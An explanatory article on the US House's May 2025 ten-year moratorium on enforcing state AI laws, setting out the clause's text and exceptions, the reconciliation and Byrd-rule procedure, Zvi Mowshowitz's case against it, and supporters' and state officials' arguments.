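# Zvi Mowshowitz on the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, May 2025

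## What the House passed, and who Zvi Mowshowitz is

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a long budget bill. A short clause in it would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate artificial intelligence. Supporters and critics both called the clause a moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from the bill, so it never took effect (law firm Mintz, *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*, 2025).

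Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the widely read newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, argued against the moratorium. Each week he publishes a long roundup of AI news with commentary, including a regular section on AI bills and their politics called "The Quest for Sane Regulations." His main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or that humans lose control of it. Many other opponents were concerned with more immediate harms, such as deepfakes, chatbots that children use and biased hiring software. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (Zvi, 2025), he called the attempt to pass the moratorium "insane."

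### Preemption, and the federal law of the time

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not make or enforce certain rules. The moratorium would have been express preemption, according to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, an explainer from the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where the idea of a moratorium began.

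Congress often preempts state law to replace fifty different rules with one national rule, but the moratorium came with no national rule. In *Policy analysis*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan therefore distinguished it from ordinary preemption, which he said requires the federal government to commit to a policy of its own. He thought the moratorium looked like a fallback for a Congress that had not agreed on a policy. The disagreement over whether it counts as ordinary preemption is partly about labels, because a state loses the power to enforce its law either way. The practical question is what federal law would remain.

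By May 2025, Congress had passed no general statute on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 dealt mainly with research and coordination between agencies, and President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January. In the week of the House vote, he signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which, as the IAPP reported, requires internet platforms to remove sexually explicit images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Federal agencies could also apply older laws, such as the ban on deceptive business practices, to AI products. No federal statute set safety requirements for the companies that develop the most capable models.

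### The provision, clause by clause

The moratorium is subsection (c) of section 43201 of *HR 1*, as the U.S. House of Representatives passed it. The two subsections before it give the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 2034, to modernize federal information technology with commercial AI. The department could use the money to replace its old business systems, adopt AI models that make it more efficient, and improve cybersecurity.

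For ten years after the bill's enactment, subsection (c) bars states and their political subdivisions from enforcing any of their laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce."

The clause bars states from enforcing AI laws but not from passing them, so a legislature could have kept passing AI laws during the ten years without being able to apply them. It covers existing laws as well as new ones, so a statute already in force would have become unenforceable on the day the bill became law.

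The clause's scope depends on how the bill defines its terms. For "artificial intelligence" it uses the definition in the 2020 act, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. An "artificial intelligence model" is a software component that implements AI and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An "artificial intelligence system" is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI, even in part.

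The broadest of the four is "automated decision system." It means any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making." A process can meet this definition without using anything most people would call AI. For example, a lender's credit score built with decades-old statistical methods seems to fit.

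The exceptions come under the heading "rule of construction." They protect:

- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to help AI along, either by removing legal obstacles to it or by streamlining procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that people can adopt it more easily;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI (the bill names design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes and fees), unless the requirement comes from federal law, or comes from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same manner;
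- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems;
- any provision of a law, to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty.

Zweifel-Keegan, who read the committee's earlier draft, noted its exceptions to exceptions and summarized their effect. States could keep enforcing technology-neutral laws. These would potentially include civil rights, consumer protection and privacy laws that treat a harm the same way whether or not AI was involved. Laws that single out AI would be blocked. His example was Colorado's AI act, which places special duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Some laws would have been blocked only in part. Nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which included some provisions that applied only to automated decisions. The states would have lost those provisions and kept the rest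 if courts could separate the two.

That reading treats each exception as sufficient by itself, which the wording does not quite support. The word "and" joins the first three, so read literally, a law must meet all three to qualify, including the requirement that its main purpose be to help AI. An ordinary ban on fraud would fail that requirement, and the exception for generally applicable laws would protect almost nothing.

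The sponsors probably did not intend this. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium, said that states would be free to use consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically, according to the IAPP. A fraud law might also escape the moratorium because a court could hold that a law that never mentions AI is not one "regulating" AI. But the redraft before the floor vote did not help his case. The committee's version put removing obstacles and streamlining procedures as separate items in the same "and" list, so read literally, it required a law to have two primary purposes, which is close to absurd. The House-passed version puts "or" between those two items and keeps "and" before the item on fees, so a judge could infer that the drafters chose each word deliberately.

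The exception for criminal penalties is simpler but narrow, and it applies to each provision separately. If a state law on deepfakes carried both a prison term and a right to sue for damages, the state could have kept the prison term, but the right to sue would have needed another exception.

### Why the sponsors used a budget bill

In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by refusing to let debate end, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so an ordinary bill to override state AI laws would have needed at least seven votes from outside the party.

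Budget reconciliation avoids this. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to change the laws in their areas to meet financial targets. The committees send in their text, the budget committee of each chamber combines it into one bill, and the Senate can pass that bill with a simple majority. In 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which also oversees technology and health care, had instructions to find $880 billion in reductions over ten years. It put the AI moratorium into the same package. Axios (2025) observed that this let Republicans advance technology policies that are normally hard to pass on their own. The president's tax cuts were also in the bill, which gave Republicans who disliked the moratorium a strong reason to vote for the whole package.

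The Byrd rule, named for Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, keeps "extraneous" provisions out of reconciliation bills. (Mowshowitz calls it the "Byrd amendment.") A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending nor federal revenue, or if the change is "merely incidental" to what the provision does apart from the budget.

Any senator can raise the objection. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains that the presiding officer rules on it with the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and that waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The coalition, which opposed the moratorium, added that a vice president can overrule the parliamentarian but that none had done so in 50 years. A successful objection removes only the offending provision from the bill, so the sponsors risked fairly little by trying.

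The Byrd rule also explains the odd pairing of a ban on state laws with a computer upgrade. Zweifel-Keegan thought the placement was deliberate. He suggested the committee was preparing to argue that a patchwork of state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI, making it harder for the Commerce Department to buy good systems with its $500 million. He expected critics to call this argument contrived.

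The text lends the critics considerable support. The House version did not make the money depend on the moratorium. Commerce would have received its $500 million whatever the states did, and a state that ignored the ban would have lost no federal funds. Before the committee met, Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* called the language unlikely to get past the Senate's rules.

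### From committee to the House floor

The House passed the moratorium eleven days after its text was published. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on Sunday 11 May (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The committee began its markup, the session in which members debate and amend a text, on Tuesday afternoon and finished on Wednesday 14 May.

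Some accounts of that session give the committee's vote as 29 to 24 and others as 30 to 24. These were votes on different parts of the package, which the committee divided into four subtitles and voted on separately. According to the minutes in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025), the Communications subtitle, which contained the moratorium, passed by 29 to 24. The 30 to 24 vote was on the Health subtitle. Democrats offered three amendments to the Communications subtitle, the last from Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat. All three lost by 24 to 29, so the attempt to remove the moratorium failed.

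The Budget Committee combined the work of all the House committees into a single bill and approved it late on Sunday 18 May. The vote was 17 to 16, with four members voting "present" (House Budget Committee, *On Favorably Reporting the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to the House*, 2025).

Republicans revised the moratorium before the bill reached the floor. The version the Budget Committee reported, preserved in the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* (2025), covered any law "regulating" AI and lacked both the phrase about interstate commerce and the exception for criminal penalties. It also counted "software" and "application" among AI systems. Dropping those two words changed little, because "tool" and "data system" stayed in and the definition of an AI model covers software anyway.

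The interstate commerce phrase probably changed little for commercial products, because most of them cross state lines. It may have mattered more for a system that a state agency builds for its own use.

The criminal exception had more substance. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material and preserving criminal penalties for abuses of AI.

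On 21 May the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate in the House, took up the bill. It voted 8 to 4 against letting the House consider an amendment by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to strike the moratorium, according to the committee's report, *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1)* (2025). The report also contains a last edit to the clause, limiting the ban to laws "of that State or a political subdivision thereof." This edit was probably meant to leave states free to enforce federal law, as some federal statutes allow state attorneys general to do.

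The House passed the bill containing the moratorium early on Thursday 22 May by 215 to 214, with one member voting "present." No Democrat voted for it and two Republicans voted against it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025). By then dozens of state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties had come out against the moratorium, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

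The full House never voted on the moratorium by itself, so the bill's narrow margin is a poor guide to what members thought of it. The Rules Committee had sent the bill to the floor under a closed rule, which allows no amendments there, and taxes and spending took up most of the attention.

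## Mowshowitz's case against the moratorium

Mowshowitz wrote about the moratorium repeatedly between May and July 2025. In May he objected mainly that Congress would remove the states' rules without replacing them. He published his fuller argument on 1 July, the day the Senate removed the moratorium, so House members did not have it when they voted.

### What he wrote in May and June

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) commented on the House committee's text in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* on 13 May, the day the committee began its markup. Most of the post is a comic paraphrase of a recent Senate hearing where OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and three other technology executives testified about AI and competition with China.

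Mowshowitz warned readers that only the words in quotation marks in his parody were literal. Near the end, he has Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for a moratorium in the Senate, ask whether the witnesses would back a ten-year ban on state AI laws called a "learning period." The parody's Altman answers that Cruz can call it whatever he needs to, as long as nobody meaningfully regulates OpenAI.

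The real exchange was milder than the parody. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Will a Moratorium on State AI Laws Advance in the US Senate*, Cruz asked about a ten-year learning period "or some form of federal preemption." Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that "one federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great to him. The parody leaves this endorsement in principle out of his answer to Cruz, although it has him ask another senator for light, federal-only rules. Mowshowitz doubted that such rules would amount to much, because Altman had also called proposals to require vetting of AI systems before release "disastrous."

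In the "My Offer Is Nothing" section of his post, Mowshowitz wrote that he could understand Congress overriding state laws while passing a light set of federal rules for AI. He thought that under the House text, Congress was instead admitting that it could not pass laws and forbidding the states to enforce their own AI laws for ten years, which he called "completely insane."

Mowshowitz approved of one part of the moratorium, its exception for state laws that help AI. He thought existing state laws might "kneecap" AI and would certainly slow its adoption, and that states should be free to fix them. He therefore shared some of the sponsors' worry about a patchwork of state rules.

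Not all of his examples of what states would lose were accurate. He said that they could not pass laws against anything, "including CSAM or deepfakes" (CSAM means child sexual abuse material). This overstated the effect of even the committee's draft, which had an exception for generally applicable laws. If that exception worked as the sponsors intended, a state could have kept enforcing a ban on abuse images that applied regardless of how they were made.

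His other example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. As Mowshowitz described it, the bill would have required companies training frontier models, the most capable ones, to tell the state they were doing so, share their safety and security protocols, and take reasonable care against catastrophic risks. Such a law applies only to AI, so both House versions of the moratorium would have blocked it.

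On 22 May, the day of the House vote, Mowshowitz mentioned the moratorium in *AI #117* only in a sarcastic aside. Vice President JD Vance had told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that energy was the most important industrial policy and that the government should clear away regulatory barriers to it. Mowshowitz agreed but called this "cheap talk," because Congress was trying to withdraw existing subsidies for new power capacity and he saw no sign of easier permits. If Congress could propose a moratorium on "any and all state bills about AI," he asked, why not one on "any and all state laws restricting the supply of electrical power"?

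Mowshowitz's suggestion that Congress override state limits on power plants was more a taunt than a plan, although he does want easier permits for them. His argument seems to be about consistency. Supporters of the moratorium said that state rules would slow American AI in its race with China. Data centers need a lot of electricity, so the same reasoning applies to state limits on power plants, which the moratorium left alone. A supporter could reply that a power plant mostly affects the people who live near it, which gives their state a better claim to regulate it than to regulate software sold everywhere.

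The same issue covers Vance's broader views on AI, which neither he nor Mowshowitz connected to the moratorium. Vance doubted that AI would cause mass job losses and worried more about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots. Asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Mowshowitz thought Vance was taking the question more seriously than he had expected.

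By 12 June, Mowshowitz was calling the moratorium "an act of lunacy" in *AI #120*. He was responding to an op-ed by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted Congress to set a transparency standard for AI companies instead. Amodei wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off."

Mowshowitz considered Amodei's request the least Congress could do, since it would only require all frontier model developers to do what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already did voluntarily. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about a law like SB 1047, but he did not think it reasonable to put off state laws until "there might no longer be any states left to pass laws."

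### The argument of 1 July

In his 1 July post, Mowshowitz discussed a remark by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. She had said that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it passed its own laws on online privacy and children's safety. Mowshowitz thought she was worried about the wrong dangers but had the logic right: "If you can't do the job, you shouldn't stop others from doing it."

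A Democratic senator had made much the same point on 3 June (*Congressional Record*, 2025). The senator said that Congress could solve the problem by passing national legislation, but that Republicans showed no interest in even starting a serious discussion.

Accepting the principle requires thinking that AI needs some rules of its own fairly soon, but not that states regulate AI well. Someone who believes that the best policy for the next ten years is to have no such rules would say that Congress was doing its job by passing the moratorium. Much of the disagreement between Mowshowitz and the sponsors is about whether AI needs such rules soon.

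#### Waiting and preempting later

Mowshowitz also asked why Congress should not wait and preempt "if and when state laws actually threaten to cause trouble in practice." He criticized the "strange idea" that Congress must act in advance because it would be stuck with any premature or unwise AI law a state passed. The moratorium itself showed that Congress could override such laws later, because it would have blocked laws already in force. In California alone, it threatened 20 existing AI laws and 30 pending proposals, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

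Some supporters seem not to have noticed that the ban also covered existing laws. In a defense of the moratorium published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, the writer said that it "simply stops states from creating new, AI-only regulations for a while." The House text instead let states create such laws but barred them from enforcing most of them, old or new.

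To test his proposal, suppose that in 2027 a state requires anyone who offers a chatbot to its residents to buy a license, at a fee high enough to drive out small companies. Under the moratorium, the state could not enforce the law, and Congress would not need to act.

Without the moratorium, companies pay the fee or leave the state until somebody fixes the law. The legislature can repeal it. If it refuses, Congress can pass a short statute that overrides chatbot licensing and leaves other AI laws alone. That takes a majority in the House, normally 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. By then the companies have spent money they will not get back, and some may have closed.

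Suppose the state instead passes a good law, one that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious accidents. The moratorium stops the state from enforcing it, and only Congress can undo that mistake, by repealing the moratorium, adding an exception or passing a federal version of the law. An ordinary bill to do any of these also needs 60 votes in the Senate. Without them, the law stays blocked until 2035.

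Mowshowitz is right that a bad state law is not legally permanent, but in practice it could last for years, as could a mistaken moratorium. Waiting looks better the rarer bad state laws are and the more slowly they do damage.

Supporters suggested that they would be common. The R Street Institute said that more than 1,000 AI bills were introduced in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. On 3 July, in *AI #123*, Mowshowitz cited an analysis of that figure by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. Adler found that roughly 40% of the bills were not really about AI and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers, which leaves about 60 bills out of 1,000. He guessed that at most about 40 bills a year mattered for frontier development. Since about 80% of state bills never become law, perhaps eight of those would.

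Mowshowitz admitted that eight laws a year could add up, that even one could matter a great deal, and that states would sometimes do stupid things. Still, a working Congress could review that many one by one. The estimate is about frontier developers and gives little idea of the burden on a bank or an employer that merely uses AI.

#### The replies

Supporters can answer that a congressional majority short of 60 votes may never manage to override even a plainly bad state law, so the budget bill was a rare chance to act. Mowshowitz did not discuss the vote count in his post of 1 July. One of his commenters on LessWrong, the forum where he also publishes, wrote that Congress was free to pass proper legislation but did not want to, and that senators could abolish the filibuster whenever they liked.

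That may be true, but it does not help a company living under a bad law. A better answer is that the same deadlock would keep Congress from undoing the moratorium. If Congress cannot correct either mistake, the choice depends on which would be worse to live with for ten years. Mowshowitz thinks AI may kill everyone, so for him leaving frontier developers without rules is clearly worse. A sponsor who sees AI as an ordinary and very profitable technology would probably say the opposite.

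The commenter was replying to another reader, who had argued that any significant state rule becomes a national rule because of how the internet works. Supporters of the moratorium said this too. According to Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*, they expected companies to design their products around the strictest state laws, effectively making California's choices national policy. Vance described the same concern in an interview with the comedian Theo Von.

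The objection is serious. Congress could legislate, but until it does, people in Texas or Ohio would live under rules written by legislators they cannot vote out. How serious the objection is depends on the rule. A company can show a notice only to Californians, but it usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state's rule about training applies everywhere in practice. Mowshowitz most wants rules about training, and with no federal safety law in place, he would presumably see their national reach as an advantage.

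Another reply comes from a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in July 2025, in *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation*. The letter called the moratorium's defeat regrettable and argued that lobbyists are most likely to get anti-competitive rules passed while a technology is new and poorly understood. On that view, a ban on state rules is most useful in the early years, when Mowshowitz would have Congress wait.

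In *AI #123*, Mowshowitz warned that anyone who passed up the debate available in 2025 would not like the one in 2026 or 2027, "or especially the one right after a major disaster." He was agreeing with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had told Congress that an accident or misuse could lead to a hasty and probably bad law. Supporters and opponents of the moratorium both fear bad regulation, but they disagree about whether legislators would write better rules after a few quiet years and whether those years would be quiet.

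#### One subject at a time

Mowshowitz also suggested that Congress could preempt each type of state AI regulation separately, once it had a federal bill ready "to do the job." For example, it could set a national standard for automated hiring decisions and override state laws on that subject, but leave state deepfake laws alone until it had a standard for deepfakes too.

Some of the industry's requests were closer to this than the House bill was. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* collected companies' requests from their submissions on President Trump's AI Action Plan. Google wanted preemption together with a national framework for frontier AI. The trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium that covered only frontier development. OpenAI also wanted a national framework, but a "purely voluntary" one, which Mowshowitz would probably not consider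 sufficient.

The drawback is that Congress would have to pass many laws instead of one, and companies would face differing state laws on every subject Congress had not yet addressed. Supporters who doubt that Congress can pass even one AI law would have little confidence in a plan that requires several.

#### How long the ban would last

The House-passed moratorium would have run until 2035. Blackburn and Cruz's compromise, announced at the end of June, cut the term to five years. Mowshowitz called this good news because the shorter term made it "more plausible that it expires before our fate is sealed."

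How much a five-year ban would have helped, compared with a ten-year one, depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, arrives. In *AI #123*, Mowshowitz quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that most people he knew who expected AGI fairly soon thought it most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. If they are right, a five-year ban would have ended before AGI arrived, while a ten-year ban would have covered about half of that period. People who expect AGI much later, or never, have little reason to accept this part of the argument.

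Mowshowitz also opposed the five-year compromise, because it "still outright bans anything that would help where it counts." The compromise was meant to let states protect children online, among other things, but it exempted only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) pointed out this limit and argued that many laws against harms from AI would inherently fail the test, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from misuse by AI.

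A law like SB 1047 would probably have done even worse, because it puts duties only on AI developers and has little to do with the subjects Blackburn wanted to protect.

#### No plan on either side

Mowshowitz was also unhappy with his allies. As far as he had heard, nobody on any side had raised the long-term governance of AI or offered a plan for it. He wrote that one side had tried to "nuke all regulations of any kind from orbit" while the other had worried about side effects on copyright.

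This criticism was a little unfair to Amodei, whose transparency proposal Mowshowitz had welcomed three weeks earlier. But Mowshowitz had also called that proposal a bare minimum, and a duty to disclose risks falls short of a plan for governing machines smarter than people, which his own post also lacked.

The complaint weakens one defense of the moratorium, the AEI writer's claim that it would hold the states back "as Congress figures out a national approach." If nobody in Congress was working on one, ten years without state laws would not have helped produce it.

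### Whether he meant all oversight

Mowshowitz sometimes wrote as though the moratorium would end every rule on AI. In *AI #120* he complained that people were treating opposition to "no rules or regulations whatsoever" as a demand for regulation. Read alone, that phrase could suggest that the bill restricted the federal government too.

Mowshowitz's claim that nothing would be left assumes both that the moratorium would stop the states and that Congress would not act. On 13 May he described the proposal as preemption of "all state and local AI-related laws." In June he objected to blocking all action "at state level while taking zero federal action," and his post of 1 July opened by describing a ban on AI-specific rules "at the state and local level."

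This claim is too strong if it refers to all law that touches AI. The AEI writer noted that privacy, consumer protection and fraud laws would still apply to AI companies. Mowshowitz accepted on 3 July that the moratorium would not have stopped states from using ordinary occupational licensing to keep AI out of law and accounting. There was also some federal law on AI, since Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act within a week of the 13 May post.

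Mowshowitz was much more accurate about catastrophic risk. Fraud statutes do not require developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and in the summer of 2025 no federal statute did either.

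## The case for the moratorium, and what state officials said it would block

According to Tech Policy Press's transcript of the House committee's markup on 14 May, Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the moratorium, said that nobody on the dais believed AI should be unregulated. He said that Congress was the right body to regulate it.

Obernolte said more than a thousand AI bills were pending in state legislatures, and a federal agency working in all 50 states would struggle to follow so many different rules. He added that private companies faced the same problem. The companies are the better example, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations.

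He also said that the Constitution gives the power to regulate interstate commerce "exclusively" to Congress, which goes too far. States routinely regulate out-of-state companies where Congress has left a subject open, and a moratorium would be unnecessary if they couldn't. But Congress can take over such a subject, and AI products sold nationwide are an obvious candidate.

In February, Obernolte wanted more than a ban. He told a technology conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing," Obsolete reported. The House text preempted state AI rules but left the federal rules for later.

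### The "learning period"

The idea came from Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024 and restated it for a House working group in April 2025. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) explained that he would have preferred Congress to override state barriers to AI comprehensively, but he doubted that it could agree on a national framework. He argued that a temporary pause would give small companies and open-source developers room to grow, and policymakers time to find out which problems needed new rules.

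Thierer's main model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and localities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. Congress made it permanent in 2016. He credited the act and other hands-off policies of the 1990s with the success of America's digital economy, which by 2022 accounted for about 10% of GDP. The policies may well have helped, but that figure doesn't measure how much.

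The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that the 1998 act covered one well-defined activity, taxation. A tax that falls only on online sales is easy to recognize, but lawyers could not agree on what "regulating" AI meant.

The R Street Institute had a closer precedent in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services and left those to competition. But airlines still had a federal safety regulator, which developers of the most capable AI models lacked.

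The House bill also differed from Thierer's proposal, which called for a pause on certain new rules, including federal ones. The House text left federal agencies free to regulate and blocked state laws already in force. Thierer said he had not written any of the bill's language, though he praised it as "an ambitious approach," according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

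### A thousand bills, small companies and China

R Street's count of more than 1,000 AI bills includes some in Congress, and many of the rest had no chance of passing. Obernolte therefore exaggerated when he described them all as pending in the states.

Other counts were much lower. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *NCSL Opposes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Legislation* (2025) put the number at about 550, in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. The Transparency Coalition counted nearly 600, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*. The counts probably differ because they use different definitions of an AI bill, a problem that Steven Adler's analysis also exposed.

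Supporters were right that legislative activity on AI was growing. Thierer's figures show 743 bills in all of 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025. The Markup reported that states enacted over 130 laws regulating AI in 2024, while Congress passed four of the more than 220 AI bills before it.

The supporters' most persuasive argument was about small companies. On 21 May Thierer asked a House subcommittee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who faces hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. A large company can hire lawyers to deal with them, but even that may not be enough. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) quotes an executive who said of the states' differing privacy laws that a major technology company could defend its conduct legally but might never be "technically compliant."

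This argument works better for some laws than for others. A rule on hiring software could affect thousands of small businesses. But R Street's own example was New York's RAISE Act, a bill aimed at developers of powerful models, few of which are small businesses.

Supporters also complained of "conflicting" state laws. Obsolete's reporter asked them to name two AI laws that required a company to do incompatible things. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but did not name two such laws. Companies could usually comply by following the strictest rule, though that still costs money.

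Obernolte said at the markup that a patchwork of state rules was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI." The Consumer Technology Association (2025), an industry group, told the House speaker that the moratorium would reinforce American leadership.

Legislators from seven states answered this in an open letter written with Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues pointed out in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* that China regulated AI far more than the United States did and had caught up anyway. They also thought compliance costs would be trivial for trillion-dollar companies. China's example suggests that a country can regulate AI and compete, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of fifty separate sets of rules. The point about trillion-dollar companies also doesn't address the cost to the entrepreneur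 in the garage.

The AEI writer also argued that while states are passing laws, Congress can say the system is working and avoid hard decisions, and that without state laws it would feel more pressure to act. The opposite seems at least as likely. Technology companies want a national law largely because they dislike having many state ones, and a ban on enforcing state laws would give them most of what they want without a national law.

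### What state officials said they would lose

Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, signed his state's AI Act in May 2024 but warned that it would create "a complex compliance regime." A year later, his spokesman told the IAPP that Polis generally supported a federal moratorium, to give Congress time to write "a true 50-state solution." According to AEI, he favored suspending state AI laws for several years, which sounds shorter than the House's ten; AEI's own writer preferred five. Both wanted the pause to end in a federal law, which the House text did not require.

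Most state officials who commented opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter through their national association. According to Obsolete, they warned that the moratorium would nullify enacted and proposed state laws on AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. Attorneys general enforce such laws and would have had to stop doing so.

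The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents legislatures run by both parties, wrote to the House committee that AI was changing too fast for states to give up their flexibility. It also thought the provision broke the Byrd rule. A week later, one of its directors gave Vermont legislators a longer list of threatened laws, including rules on algorithmic bias, scams against older people and possibly children's use of social media (Tabin, 2025, *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*). She said federal law should set a minimum and let states go further, because they respond to new technology faster than Congress.

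Tabin's list also included protection from the noise and energy costs of data centers, which seems doubtful, because a noise limit on every industrial building, or even on every data center, does not single out AI.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) objected more narrowly that the moratorium threatened its rules on automated decisions, which would let consumers find out how businesses used such technology and opt out of it. The agency's director, Tom Kemp, wrote on 12 May that the moratorium would also overrule the nearly nine and a half million Californians who voted in 2020 for the measure that told the agency to write those rules. He noted that federal laws on medical and financial privacy let states add stronger protections, and he asked Congress to take the same approach here.

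On 20 May, members of the California Legislature (2025) from both parties sent House leaders a letter. They listed recent state laws they expected the moratorium to block, including laws that ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material, require disclosure of AI training data, and give performers rights over digital copies of themselves. The signers included Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote SB 1047, and the Republican Carl DeMaio. They agreed that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable and said they would support targeted federal rules for high-risk AI.

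The California legislators also thought the moratorium was probably unconstitutional. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court relied on that amendment to strike down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to pass laws or refrain from passing them. The legislators argued that the moratorium was such an order because it set no federal rules for the companies that make or use AI.

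Supporters had a good reply in the same decision. The Court explained that the airline act was valid, even though it is worded as a ban on state action, because it gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. A court could read the moratorium as giving AI companies a similar right. The moratorium also barred states only from enforcing laws, so legislators could have kept voting on them. But the Court described the airlines' right as subject to federal limits, and the moratorium added none. The outcome in court would have been uncertain, and no court had to decide because the moratorium never became law.

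### How much oversight would have gone

R Street said that existing safeguards would stay in place, while Gonzalez and colleagues wrote that states could not regulate AI "in any way." R Street was closer to the truth about general law, but the state officials were mostly right about laws written specifically for AI. Four kinds of law show what the House-passed version would have blocked and what it would have allowed, assuming that courts treated each exception as enough by itself to exempt a law, as the sponsors seem to have intended.

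#### A general law against consumer fraud

Under the moratorium, a state could still have enforced an ordinary ban on deceptive business practices against an AI company, according to supporters, Tabin, and Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*. Such laws can be effective. Texas's attorney general reached a settlement with a health care AI company accused of making deceptive claims, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025).

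The exception protects a requirement in a general law only if it applies in the same way to non-AI systems with "comparable functions," and it is not obvious what is comparable to a chatbot that poses as a girlfriend. In *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm Goodwin expected litigation over this exception for "a plethora of state laws."

#### A deepfake law with criminal penalties

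The House-passed version let states prosecute people for making or sharing illegal deepfakes. Most of the officials' letters quoted or addressed the committee's earlier draft, which had no exception for criminal penalties, so their warnings about abuse images were more justified when written than after the House vote.

Victims would probably have lost any right to sue that applied only to AI-made images. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act would not have replaced that right because, as Brookings noted, it gives victims no right to sue.

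#### Colorado's AI Act

The moratorium would have made Colorado's act unenforceable because, as Zweifel-Keegan noted, the act singles out AI. It covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that build or use such systems have duties under the act that are meant to prevent discrimination. Thierer had named the act as one a moratorium should address.

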